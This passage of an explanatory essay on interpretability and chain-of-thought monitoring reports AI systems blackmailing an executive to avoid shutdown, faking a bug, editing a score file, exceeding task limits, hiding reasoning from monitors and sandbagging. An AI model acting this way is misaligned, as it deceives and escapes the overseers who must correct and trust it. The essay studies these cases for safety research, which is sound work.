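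Rudin's claim is about structured data with meaningful features, such as a table with columns for age, income and number of prior offences. For such data, she finds that complex methods often have no significant advantage over simple ones. Photographs are harder, because a pixel means nothing by itself. Her group has built image networks that identify a bird by comparing parts of the picture with parts of training pictures, with little or no loss of accuracy. People can see which parts the network matched, but the network still computes their similarity from features it learned rather than features people wrote.

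Text is harder still, because the effect of a word depends on the words around it and a general-purpose language model has to handle tasks that nobody listed in advance. Its developers therefore cannot start from a table of 20 sensible columns. In 2024, *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* reported that attempts to build networks whose neurons each have one meaning had proved difficult, and suggested that building such networks might be impractical until developers had orders of magnitude more computing power.

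In the most relevant attempt since then, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models with most weights forced to zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. For several simple tasks, they could then isolate a small circuit whose parts often corresponded to natural concepts. Forcing more weights to zero made the circuits easier to understand but the models less capable, which is the trade-off that Rudin doubts. Larger models improved this trade-off, which gives her view some support. But the researchers had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and even a modest language model today has billions.

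So Rudin's argument does not yet extend to general-purpose language models, and nobody has shown that a readable model can match them. The argument does apply to many of the decisions that people most want to contest, including bail, credit and some medical triage, where the data already comes in tables. A language model could help here, for example by writing a new point score for a hospital. A nurse could follow every decision made with the score, even if nobody could explain how the language model chose the points.

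## How much researchers can see inside current language models

Theory does not settle premise 1, so the question is how much of a capable language model's reasoning people can recover in practice. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study a trained network's weights and activations to try to work out which algorithms it has learned.

### Finding features with a sparse dictionary

Because of superposition, researchers look for the directions of features rather than studying single units. A sparse dictionary is a long list of such directions, together with a way to express any set of activations as a sum of just a few of them:

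x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here x is the list of activations in a layer at one point in a text, each d is the direction of one feature, and each f is that feature's strength, which is zero or positive. The number of features n is usually much larger than the number of units. A small auxiliary network learns the directions, and also learns to calculate the strengths from x. In a typical version, its training minimizes

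error² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

where the error is the distance between x and the sum. The first term penalizes a dictionary that loses information, the second penalizes one that uses many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them.

The three-feature layer from the previous section shows why the second term is necessary. A text about dogs and taxes produces the pair (0.5, 0.87). One unit of "dogs" plus one unit of "taxes" gives this pair, but so do two units of "dogs", two of "taxes" and one of "violins", because equal amounts of all three cancel out. The first combination has a total strength of 2 and the second has 5, so training favours the first, which is correct.

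The same pressure can also produce odd features that combine several concepts. If the dictionary has a spare entry, training can fill it with a "dogs and taxes" feature, in the direction (0.5, 0.87), which accounts for the text with a total strength of only 1. Real dictionaries contain many such combinations, including a feature for law and government in Texas.

Researchers then read passages in which a feature is active and give it a label based on what the passages have in common.

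### Tracing an answer

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used features to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, produced individual answers. The researchers' dictionary, a variant called a cross-layer transcoder, had 30 million features across all the model's layers. A cross-layer transcoder predicts what the model's own units will pass on to later layers, so it can replace them.

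One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model correctly completed with "Austin". It might have worked out that the state is Texas and then found the capital of Texas, or it might have memorized a direct link between Dallas and Austin. The researchers investigated as follows:

1. They ran the prompt through the model and used the dictionary's features in place of the model's units.
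2. The features did not reproduce the original activations exactly, so the researchers added "error nodes" to make up the difference. They also copied the model's attention patterns, which determine how much information each position in the text draws from earlier ones.
3. They calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer. The result is an attribution graph, with features as points and contributions as arrows.
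4. They removed the points and arrows that had little effect on the answer.
5. They labelled the remaining features and grouped related ones by hand.

In the simplified graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activate a group that promotes saying the name of a capital. The Texas features and the capital group both activate a group that promotes saying "Austin". An arrow also runs directly from Dallas to Austin, so the model used the two-step route and a shortcut at the same time.

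A graph describes the substitute built from the dictionary, which may work differently from the real model. To check it, the researchers changed the activations of the original Claude 3.5 Haiku:

| Change | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Suppress the "Dallas" features | "Texas" features weaken, and the model names other state capitals |
| Suppress the "say a capital" features | The model completes the sentence with something other than a capital |
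| Replace the "Texas" features with "California" features | The model answers "Sacramento" |

The California features came from the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". The researchers put most weight on how the swap affected the final answer, because some of the effects on intermediate features follow automatically from the way they make their changes. If the model had relied only on a memorized link, swapping the state should not have produced "Sacramento". The explanation meets the standard set earlier for the 2015 argument, because a person can follow it and the experiment could have proved it wrong.

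The method can also contradict the researchers' expectations. When they gave the model the first line of a rhyming couplet, ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it began the second line. The researchers had expected it to choose a rhyme only when it reached the end of that line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit".

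### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The estimate is rough and depends on their own judgement of what counted as satisfying. Their published examples come from that quarter, and even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

The missing parts have several causes. Nobody can interpret the error nodes. The graphs take the attention patterns as given, so they don't explain why the model drew on one earlier word rather than another. The substitute may also reach the same answer through steps that don't exist in the original. In about half of the poems, the researchers found no sign of planning, and they could not tell whether the model had not planned or the dictionary lacked the relevant features.

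An experienced researcher reading one of these graphs can often spot the main mechanism within ten minutes and get the overall picture in one to two hours. Experiments take additional time. Each graph covers only one step of the output, so at an hour per graph, a 500-word answer would take at least 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work.

These gaps matter most when an inspection finds nothing wrong. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model contains a dangerous mechanism, and that an inspection would detect it 25% of the time, with no false alarms. A clean result lowers the probability only to about 8%. If the inspection would detect it 95% of the time, the probability falls to about 0.6%. These figures are illustrative, but Lindsey and colleagues warn that people should take very little reassurance when their own method finds no problems.

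### Reading the words a model is disposed to say

Another method takes less compute and is easier to apply to large models, but it covers less of the model's computation. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduced this method, called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. For each word or word fragment in a model's vocabulary, the J-lens finds the direction in the activations that makes the model more likely to produce that word, immediately or later in the text.

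Let h be the activations at some layer, and let h_final be the activations at the last layer, at the same position or any later one. The derivative ∂h_final/∂h measures how a small change in h would affect h_final. The researchers calculated these derivatives for 1,000 samples of text and took the average, J. Leaving out a rescaling step, the scores for all the words are then

scores = W · J · h

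where W is the set of weights that the model itself uses to turn its last layer into scores for the next word. The words with the highest scores form the readout. Averaging over many texts is important, because a derivative from a single prompt mixes the model's general disposition to mention something with the particular use of that concept in the prompt.

For example, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the readout at intermediate layers, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. Work on saliency maps has shown that a sensible readout can be misleading, so the researchers also tested whether the "spider" representation affected the answer. When they replaced the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction and left the rest of the activations unchanged, the model's answer changed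 from 8 to 6.

They then measured how much of the model's internal representation of such a concept the lens captures. For 90 questions with an unstated middle step, they found the pattern for that step without the lens, by averaging the activations on other prompts that implied the same concept. They split this pattern into a part made up of J-lens directions and a remainder. The J-lens part accounted for only about 10–15% of the pattern's variance (roughly, how much the pattern differs from the average). But swapping that part for the corresponding part of another concept's pattern produced the answer that fitted the new concept in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder instead did so in 28% of trials, and in 6% when the researchers also held the relevant J-lens directions fixed.

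Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the part of the activations that a small number of J-lens directions, usually no more than 25, can express. J-space never accounts for more than 10% of the variance in the activations. But a small part of the activations can have a large effect on the answer, so this figure doesn't measure how much of the model's reasoning the lens covers. In roughly the first third of the layers, the lens's readouts are mostly uninterpretable.

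Other experiments give a better idea of what the lens misses. In one, the researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped the "Spanish" direction for the "French" one. When they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the answer changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when they asked the model to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The swap evidently did not reach the information about language that guided the model's writing.

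The researchers also removed the strongest J-lens directions across many layers. At the highest setting, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, but performance on sentiment classification and multiple-choice tests was nearly unaffected. Accordingly, Anthropic states in a summary that the J-space is not involved in most of what a language model does, including speaking fluently and recalling simple facts.

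The name "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory that information becomes conscious when many parts of the brain can use it. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an outside explanation that reproduces a small example on an open model, concludes that the results do not show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

The lens has other limitations. It produces a list of words without the relations between them, so a readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model combined them. It works best for concepts with single-word names. Some readouts make no sense to the researchers. They also have no general way to predict which tasks will depend on the J-space.

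### Comparing weaker and stronger models

The case of Claude 3.5 Haiku establishes premise 1, read literally, because it was a capable commercial system and a specialist team at the company that built it could explain only part of what it did. The stronger reading is that researchers tend to understand less of a model as models become more capable. Testing that requires applying the same method to weaker and stronger models and comparing how much of each it can explain.

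In the workspace study, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the middle step in a set of 50 two-step questions on three models from the same generation. The intended answer became the model's first choice in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5, the smallest model, and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

This is the opposite of what we would expect under the stronger reading, but it is weak evidence against it. If each question counts as one trial, the difference is 27 successes against 35, which could be partly luck. The test also measures how often researchers can redirect an answer, and they might succeed more often with a larger model because it knows more facts. Most importantly, the questions were about simple topics like spiders' legs. Greater capability might not change how a model answers such questions but still make its reasoning about advanced mathematics much harder to follow.

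Lindsey and colleagues report that features representing the same concept in several languages were more common in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller, less capable model. This fits the rising part of Olah's curve, where stronger models form cleaner concepts. A feature for "small" that works in both English and Chinese should be easier to label than two separate ones, but the whole model may not be easier to understand.

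Neither result reaches the range where Olah expected concepts to become alien. The estimate of useful insight on a quarter of prompts comes from a single model, so it cannot show a trend either. Gurnee and colleagues say they do not know how the workspace changes with model size. The image-recognition study by Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel compared models more systematically and found neither an improvement nor a clear decline in interpretability with scale.

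### Searching for a hidden objective

An auditor doesn't need to understand a whole model if inspection reliably finds the parts that could cause harm. In 2025, Marks and colleagues created a test case for such inspection and used it to study auditing with and without access to a model's internals. They trained a language model to exploit supposed biases in reward models, the programs that score answers during training. One supposed bias was a preference for recipes containing chocolate. The model also learned to hide from users that it was catering to these biases.

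Lindsey and colleagues traced how a model with this objective produced its answers. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, it replied "Chocolate". The graph showed that features about reward-model biases contributed only weakly to this answer. Several stronger routes ran directly from general recipe features to "chocolate", as if training had also made the behaviour a habit. Suppressing the bias features still changed the answer to "vegetables". The researchers were surprised to find these features active in every conversation with a user, even those unrelated to the biases.

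Gurnee and colleagues later applied the J-lens to the model from Marks and colleagues. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 words at the start of the model's answers, even for questions like "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word appeared in a comparison model without the hidden objective.

That is an impressive signal, but the researchers knew the objective and therefore which words to count. An auditor without that knowledge would have had to notice "reward" and "bias" in a list dominated by ordinary words like "chat" and "assistant", and guess why they were there. The result shows that researchers could find traces of an objective they already knew, which is easier than discovering an unknown one.

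The same caution applies to a second deliberately misaligned model, which had learned to cheat on programming tasks. On ordinary coding requests, its readouts included words such as "fake" and "secretly", which hardly ever appeared in those of an untampered version. These words were already common after the model had trained on documents about cheating, before it had practised cheating through reinforcement learning. It is therefore hard to know whether they indicated an intention to deceive or just a topic that the model associated with coding.

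### Inspection before release

Developers have also used these methods to audit models before release. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes an example from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0% of cases on Anthropic's existing tests, which the DeepMind team attributes to the model recognizing the tests and choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Anthropic researchers found a direction in the model's activations associated with recognizing a test. When they subtracted it and reran the tests, the rate of misbehaviour rose to roughly 8%.

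Gurnee and colleagues obtained a similar result with the J-lens. They put Sonnet 4.5 in a fictional office where it could read the company's email. The model found evidence that an executive was having an affair and learned that the same executive planned to shut it down that day. Before the model wrote anything, the readouts included "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". The researchers then removed the directions for a set of words about tests and simulations. The share of runs in which the model said the situation was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and the number in which it attempted blackmail rose from 0 to 13 out of 180.

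In both cases, inspection showed that the model got a perfect score on a behavioural test partly because it recognized the test. Removing a direction may disturb other processing too, so the blackmail figure is not an estimate of what Sonnet 4.5 would do in a real office. In most of the altered runs, the model still refused, usually on ethical grounds.

The examples from 2026 come from Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. In one, the model failed to find a bug in a piece of software as it was supposed to, and decided to insert a fake one and report it as a discovery. The J-lens readout included "panic" as the model changed course, and "fake" before it had written anything that suggested deception. In another, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance but edited the file containing the score, and the readout included "manipulation". In a third, it had a subordinate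 AI agent approve an action and then treated the approval as a human's, while the readout included "fake" and "fraud".

A careful reader of these transcripts could have identified the misconduct from the actions alone. The readouts make it less plausible that the false bug was an honest mistake, but they would be more valuable if they exposed problems in transcripts that look innocent. Gurnee and colleagues recommend using the lens to flag transcripts for review because it takes little computation, only one matrix multiplication per layer. They don't consider it sufficient for monitoring a model, partly because well-practised misbehaviour might bypass the J-space altogether, as fluent Spanish does.

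### The dispute over mechanistic interpretability

Researchers disagree about whether more work will close the gaps. In April 2025 Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay that called for more effort on mechanistic interpretability and predicted something like an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott responded in May with *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025).

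Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that large networks are complex systems like the weather, which meteorologists do not study by following every molecule. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while a person can work with perhaps a paragraph of explanation, which is about a kilobyte, or a billionth of the size. If such a short account could capture what the model does, they suggest, developers could presumably have built a much smaller model. A summary could describe the general pattern but would omit the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

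The compression argument gives strong reason to doubt that an entire model can be explained in a paragraph. It is weaker for single answers, such as the capital of Texas, because most of what a model has learned has no bearing on any one of them. Still, Lindsey and colleagues concede that a faithful account of even a simple answer apparently requires an overwhelmingly large graph. Their readable version leaves out most of that graph, and nobody can be sure that the omitted parts never matter.

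Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's record, citing the failures of saliency maps and a 2021 study of the language model BERT. In that study, the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron followed a clear pattern, but the pattern vanished when the researchers used a different collection of text. Labeling features by reading examples can therefore mislead. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months tracing how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, performed one task, but the parts they identified did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the returns from interpretability have been "roughly nonexistent" and that it should receive fewer resources.

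They would rather start from patterns of activity across many neurons and use these to detect or change properties such as honesty. Researchers used much the same approach to subtract test recognition from Sonnet 4.5, and the J-lens also relies on directions that can involve many units. These later results support their preference for patterns over individual parts, but also make it hard to maintain that looking inside models has achieved almost nothing. Lindsey and colleagues accept that pattern-based methods are useful for testing a hypothesis, but argue that tracing features is better for finding hypotheses nobody would have guessed, as with the planned rhymes.

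Google DeepMind's team had more reason to be optimistic than Hendrycks, a long-standing sceptic, so its change of course is especially significant. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, the standard form of sparse dictionary, and mostly judged them by how accurately they reproduced activations for a given number of active features. It later decided that this measure had taught it little, because nobody knew how accurate the reproduction had to be for researchers to understand the model. Tests on practical tasks were more informative, and the results were often disappointing. For example, the team had predicted that classifiers built on these features would perform better on unfamiliar data, but this was largely false.

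Google DeepMind describes its interpretability team's new approach as "pragmatic interpretability". Researchers choose a problem that matters for safety, find a measurable task that stands in for it, and use whatever method works, starting with the simplest. Neel Nanda, who leads the team and helped found the field, cites the Sonnet 4.5 audit in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) as a case where a simple method, steering the model's activations, worked better than complex ones. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, reports that Nanda considers the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead" and sees no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AI systems are thinking.

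The team does not claim that complete reverse-engineering is impossible or that everyone should abandon it. One commenter on its announcement objected that major scientific advances rarely come from people who demand a practical payoff within ten years, and that nobody could have justified Newton's or Darwin's work that way in advance. Another replied that most progress comes from modest improvements, which could substantially reduce the risk from AI even if nobody ever develops a deep theory of intelligence.

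The two camps disagree less about the current state of the methods. Nanda co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) with Jack Lindsey and Joshua Batson, two of the Anthropic researchers who traced the Dallas answer. The camps disagree mainly about what to attempt next. A pragmatic project can succeed by repairing a safety test, as the Sonnet 4.5 audit did, while leaving most of the model's reasoning as obscure as before.

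## Whether a system's own account of its reasoning can be trusted

Specialists may need hours to trace one answer through a network, so asking the system how it reached its answer would be far easier. The transparency project that GiveWell cited in 2015 aimed for systems that explain themselves, and language models now do so fluently on almost any subject. But an explanation helps people check a system only if it is faithful, meaning that it matches the process that produced the answer.

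### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues compared a model's explanation with its internal process for a simple sum. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59, and it correctly answered 95. Their attribution graph, which traces how features contribute to an answer, contained two paths that ran side by side:

- **Rough size:** features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activated a feature for sums near 92.
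- **Last digit:** features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activated a feature for sums ending in 5. The model had in effect memorized the addition table for single digits.

The two paths together give the answer, because 95 is the only number close to 92 that ends in 5.

The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. Children learn this method at school, and it gives the right result, but it isn't what the graph showed. The first step is partly right, because the model did look up 6 plus 9, but the rest of the explanation describes carrying instead of estimating the sum's size.

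The last-digit features affect the model's output. In a journal citation where the model had to predict the year 1995, the researchers replaced the features for "6 plus 9" with those for "9 plus 9", and the prediction changed to 1998.

Lindsey and colleagues trace the mismatch to training. The model learned to add because this improved its predictions. It learned to explain addition by imitating people's explanations of their own methods in its training text. Nothing in this process makes the explanation depend on how the model adds.

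Another of the same model's explanations fits its internals much better. The researchers described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure and pain under her ribs, and asked which other symptom a doctor should check for. The model suggested visual disturbances, and explained that the case pointed to preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Features for preeclampsia were active before it answered, although the word was not in the question. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits a gallbladder problem.

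The difference may arise because doctors reason from symptoms to a diagnosis, so a textbook-style medical explanation can also be true of the model, whereas no textbook describes the way Claude adds numbers. If this is right, explanations will be least reliable where a system has found its own way of doing something, which is also where people most need them. But two examples are not enough to establish the pattern.

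### Testing written reasoning with hints

The explanation of 36 + 59 came after the answer, so it could not have helped produce that answer. A chain of thought, by contrast, is the intermediate text that a language model writes before its final answer. Developers use reinforcement learning to train "reasoning models" to write long ones. Because the model reads this text back as it continues, the text may be part of the reasoning, but it may also leave out something that affected the answer.

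Researchers often test for such omissions with hints:

1. They ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask again with a hint in the prompt that points to a different option, for example a remark that the user thinks the answer is C.
3. They select the cases where the model switches to the hinted option. In these cases, the hint probably caused the change.
4. They check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

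Suppose a model switches to the hinted answer on 100 questions and mentions the hint on 30 of them, an acknowledgment rate of 30%. The researchers also need to know how often its answers change by chance. If 20 of the 100 switches would have happened anyway, the hint caused only about 80.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied this kind of test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). The models sometimes used a hint without mentioning it in their written reasoning. A reader would see a sensible argument for option C and could not tell that the model would have argued for B without the hint.

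According to the review of earlier work in *Lie to Me* (2026), one test found the reasoning models QwQ-32b, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 substantially more faithful than comparable non-reasoning models. But the test used only one set of questions and one kind of hint, in which the user suggests an answer.

Planted hints are artificial, so *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions. One sign is a model giving the same answer to two questions that should have opposite answers. For instance, a model might say yes both when asked whether river A is longer than river B and when asked whether B is longer than A, with a different argument each time. At least one argument must be wrong, and the pair suggests the model was inclined to say yes and found reasons afterwards. Reasoning models did better on these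 questions too, but were not entirely faithful.

Researchers have also tested whether the answer changes when they edit the chain of thought by cutting it short, inserting mistakes or paraphrasing it. For example, if they change the distance a train travels from 60 km to 90 km, a model that relies on its written reasoning should give a different arrival time. If the answer stays the same, the model probably reached it without relying on that text. As *Lie to Me* recounts, such experiments suggest that faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning, so a single percentage can't describe how faithful a model's chain of thought is.

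### Why difficult tasks leave more evidence

A chain of thought can omit things and still be very useful to an observer. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organizations argue that it offers a rare opportunity to oversee AI systems. They give two reasons why a model might reveal its reasoning in text. It may need to write out its reasoning to complete the task, or it may just tend to do so even when it doesn't need to.

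The argument from need depends on the transformer, the network design behind nearly all leading language models. As a transformer computes each word, information moves up through its layers. Later positions in the text can use what the lower layers computed for earlier words, but information can return from a high layer to a low one only when the model writes a word and reads it. A model with 100 layers can therefore take only about 100 steps in sequence before it has to write something down. To solve a problem that takes 1,000 steps, each depending on the last, it has to write some intermediate results in the text.

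People might still not understand the text, because a model could in principle use ordinary words with private meanings. Korbak and colleagues think this is unlikely by default, because models learn from human writing and tend to keep using words as people do.

The argument also doesn't guarantee that the text includes the part an overseer needs. Suppose a model has to plan a complicated change to a company's software and decides to leave a security hole in it. The model may need to write out the plan, but the decision about the hole takes only a few steps and might never appear in the text. Korbak and colleagues admit that it is an open question whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning, but they think many do, especially those that involve planning ahead and avoiding detection.

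Models have often written down their intentions. Some that exploited flaws in their training tasks wrote phrases like "Let's hack" in their chains of thought. Others wrote that they thought they were being tested. An overseer can use such remarks when they appear, but their absence is much weaker evidence, since a model that does not need to write down its intentions may stop doing so.

### Reasoning that never becomes text

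A change in the design of models could let them reason without writing out their steps. Hao and colleagues explored one such design in 2024. Their model could feed the list of activations from its last layer directly back in as its next input, without first turning it into a word. People cannot read this list, but the design is attractive because several thousand numbers can convey far more information than a word. Choosing one word from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits.

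In *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...*, Jeremy Kahn (2026) reports that OpenAI has since used a related design, "recurrent depth", in part of GPT-6 Astra, a leading commercial model released in September 2026. Models with this design, also called looped transformers, pass their activations through the same block of layers several times before writing each word. A 100-layer model that runs 40 of its layers five times can take 260 sequential steps between words instead of 100. Kahn reports that looped models have matched ordinary ones in some studies with 50% to 90% less computing power, which gives developers a strong commercial reason to use them.

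Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that if the first reports were true, the company seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines" in the industry. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company cared deeply about monitoring the chain of thought. He and his colleagues said the company had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Several experts were less worried about Astra itself than about the precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting organization AI Futures Project, said other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not.

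This obstacle differs from those that arise because networks are large or their concepts are strange, since developers can choose whether to build a model that reasons mostly in text. A company that does so gives up some efficiency for the sake of oversight, and its competitors may not make the same choice.

Training can also make the text less informative if it rewards a model for how its reasoning looks. OpenAI's stated practice is therefore to hide the chain of thought from the automated graders that score a model's work during training. However, Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses OpenAI's disclosure that graders had access to the chain of thought in some of the training of recent models. The outside reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the evidence on whether this had made the models harder to monitor.

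### Measuring monitorability

Monitorability is how well an observer can predict properties of a model's behaviour by reading its chain of thought. It is easier to test than faithfulness, because researchers can check a prediction about behaviour without knowing everything that happened inside the model. A chain of thought may look faithful and still be useless to a monitor if it describes most of the model's reasoning accurately but omits the one fact that explains a harmful action.

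Guan and colleagues at OpenAI published a set of monitorability tests in December 2025. One model performs a task, and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did. The researchers compare the monitor's answer with what they know to be true. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes three kinds of test:

- **Intervention:** The researchers change something in the task, for example by adding a hint. The monitor has to tell whether this affected the model's answer.
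- **Process:** The model solves a problem that has only a few valid solutions, such as a mathematical problem that requires certain theorems. The monitor has to identify the steps it took.
- **Outcome:** The model's output has some property that the researchers can measure reliably, such as whether its code cheats on a programming test. The monitor has to predict that property.

The score, which OpenAI calls g-mean², is the share of positive cases that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of negative cases that it clears. If a monitor catches 80% of cheating and clears 90% of honest work, it scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Because the two shares are multiplied, a monitor can't score well by flagging every case. It would catch all the cheating but clear none of the honest work, and score 1 × 0 = 0.

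Guan and colleagues found that monitors generally did better when models wrote longer chains of thought. Monitors that could read the chain of thought also did substantially better than those given only the model's actions and final answers. The advantage is clearest when a model deliberately does badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Its wrong answers look the same as honest mistakes, but its chain of thought may show that it could have answered correctly.

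*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes having a language model grade a chain of thought for legibility (roughly, whether a reader can follow it) and coverage (roughly, whether it contains the reasoning behind the answer). Developers could run this check often, but the grader may give high marks to an argument that looks complete even if the model being graded did not use it.

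### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI reported in September 2026 that Astra was substantially less monitorable than its earlier models. It used the same tests to compare Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol:

| What the monitor could see | Astra's score compared with Sol's |
| --- | --- |
| Chain of thought only | Lower at most lengths, with a smaller gap for longer chains |
| Actions and final answers only | Higher |
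| Everything | Lower at most lengths |

Most of the decline in the first row occurs because Astra writes less. More of its chains of thought were very short or empty, and these often lacked the evidence the monitor needed. Its score mostly recovered when its chains of thought were longer.

In a few tests, Astra remained harder to monitor even when it wrote as much as Sol. One test used health questions with a change involving the patient's opinion. The change affected Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave what looked like an independent medical reason. The hint experiments found the same omission in earlier reasoning models. Oddly, Astra's final answers acknowledged the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did, even though its chain of thought was less open about it.

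Not every improvement in the second row is reassuring. In one test, both models hid confidential figures in a document. Astra was easier to catch, but only because it was worse at hiding them. It usually put them in conspicuous blocks of code, whereas Sol used subtler methods.

OpenAI also measured how well the models could control their chains of thought on request, using harmless instructions such as avoiding certain words or writing only in lower case. This ability is a warning sign because a model that can shape its reasoning on request might also be able to hide it from a monitor. In chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens (words or parts of words), Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. Astra could also make its reasoning appear to be about a different question.

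When OpenAI prevented Astra from using a chain of thought, the model could still complete a much wider range of tasks than its predecessors. This is the finding that bears most directly on Korbak and colleagues' argument, because a model has no need to reveal its reasoning on tasks it can do without writing anything down. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the length of such tasks, measured by how long they take people, may have grown about tenfold.

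OpenAI found no sign that Astra could conceal complex reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text. This suggests a scheme that required complex reasoning would still leave traces. Most of the worrying results on evading monitors came from tests where researchers had told the model to evade them.

The cause of the decline is unclear. OpenAI is "quite confident" that the looped architecture did not cause the increase in control, and fairly confident that graders did not put significant direct pressure on the chain of thought. Control grew during reinforcement learning and was associated with the ability to work silently. Pachocki had predicted that monitoring might become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture.

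These results are some of the best evidence for the stronger reading of premise 1, the claim that understanding tends to shrink as capability grows. On the same tests, the stronger model was harder to monitor than a weaker one from the same company. But the results cover only one step between generations, and the monitor was Sol itself, which may be better at monitoring reasoning in its own style than in Astra's. The tests also measure only how well an AI monitor can detect particular facts, and a person would need more than that to follow the reasoning as a whole.

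### What observers can still learn from Astra's text

Astra's chain of thought remains informative in some important cases. The AI Security Institute gave the model difficult security exercises in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to be on by accident. In a group of runs especially likely to provoke attacks on outside targets, Astra considered the limits of its task in its chain of thought every time, but often exceeded them anyway. It frequently asked for permission, and sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages, in some cases after recognizing in its chain of thought that they were automated.

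An investigator who saw only the actions might have concluded that Astra mistook the messages for approval. Its written reasoning rules this out in the cases where it recognized the messages for what they were. Investigators used the same kind of evidence after OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that reading the agents' chains of thought was one of the only ways to piece together what had happened.

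Lower monitorability also makes other safety results harder to interpret. OpenAI reran more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and reported 34 flags for serious misbehaviour by Astra, compared with 73 for Sol. If monitors miss more of what Astra does, that could explain part of the drop. The effect may be small for conspicuous actions, such as using a password without permission, because a monitor can detect these without reading any reasoning. It could be much larger for deception or sandbagging. OpenAI advises readers to consider the limits of its monitoring when interpreting its alignment results.

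OpenAI has said that it will not accept further decline in monitorability "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model is well-behaved. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November 2026 it was evaluating monitorability during training as well as before deployment. A team from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, will spend four months inside OpenAI checking some of this, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The team will assess, among other claims, whether the reasoning behind any attempt by a model to subvert its developers would be detectable.

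### Asking a model about its internal states

If more reasoning takes place in activations, it would help if models could report on those activations. A system introspects when it reports its internal states by accessing them rather than by guessing from outside evidence. Introspection is difficult to test through conversation because models are trained on many descriptions of what it is like and can imitate them.

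Jack Lindsey, who led the study of Claude's addition, got around this by putting a known state into the model and asking about it. In work that first appeared in 2025, Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions for a genuine case:

- The report is accurate.
- It depends on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report. A model that calls itself a language model is accurate, but it may only be repeating what it learned in training.
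- The dependence is internal. A model that notices it keeps writing about the sea, and concludes that the sea is on its mind, has only read its own output.
- The model represents the fact that it is in that state. If researchers push a model towards the word "love" while it completes the sentence "I am thinking about", it may write "love" without having recognized anything.

The main experiment works like this:

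1. The researchers record the model's activations on a text in capital letters, and subtract its activations on a comparison text. The difference is a direction v that stands for "all caps".
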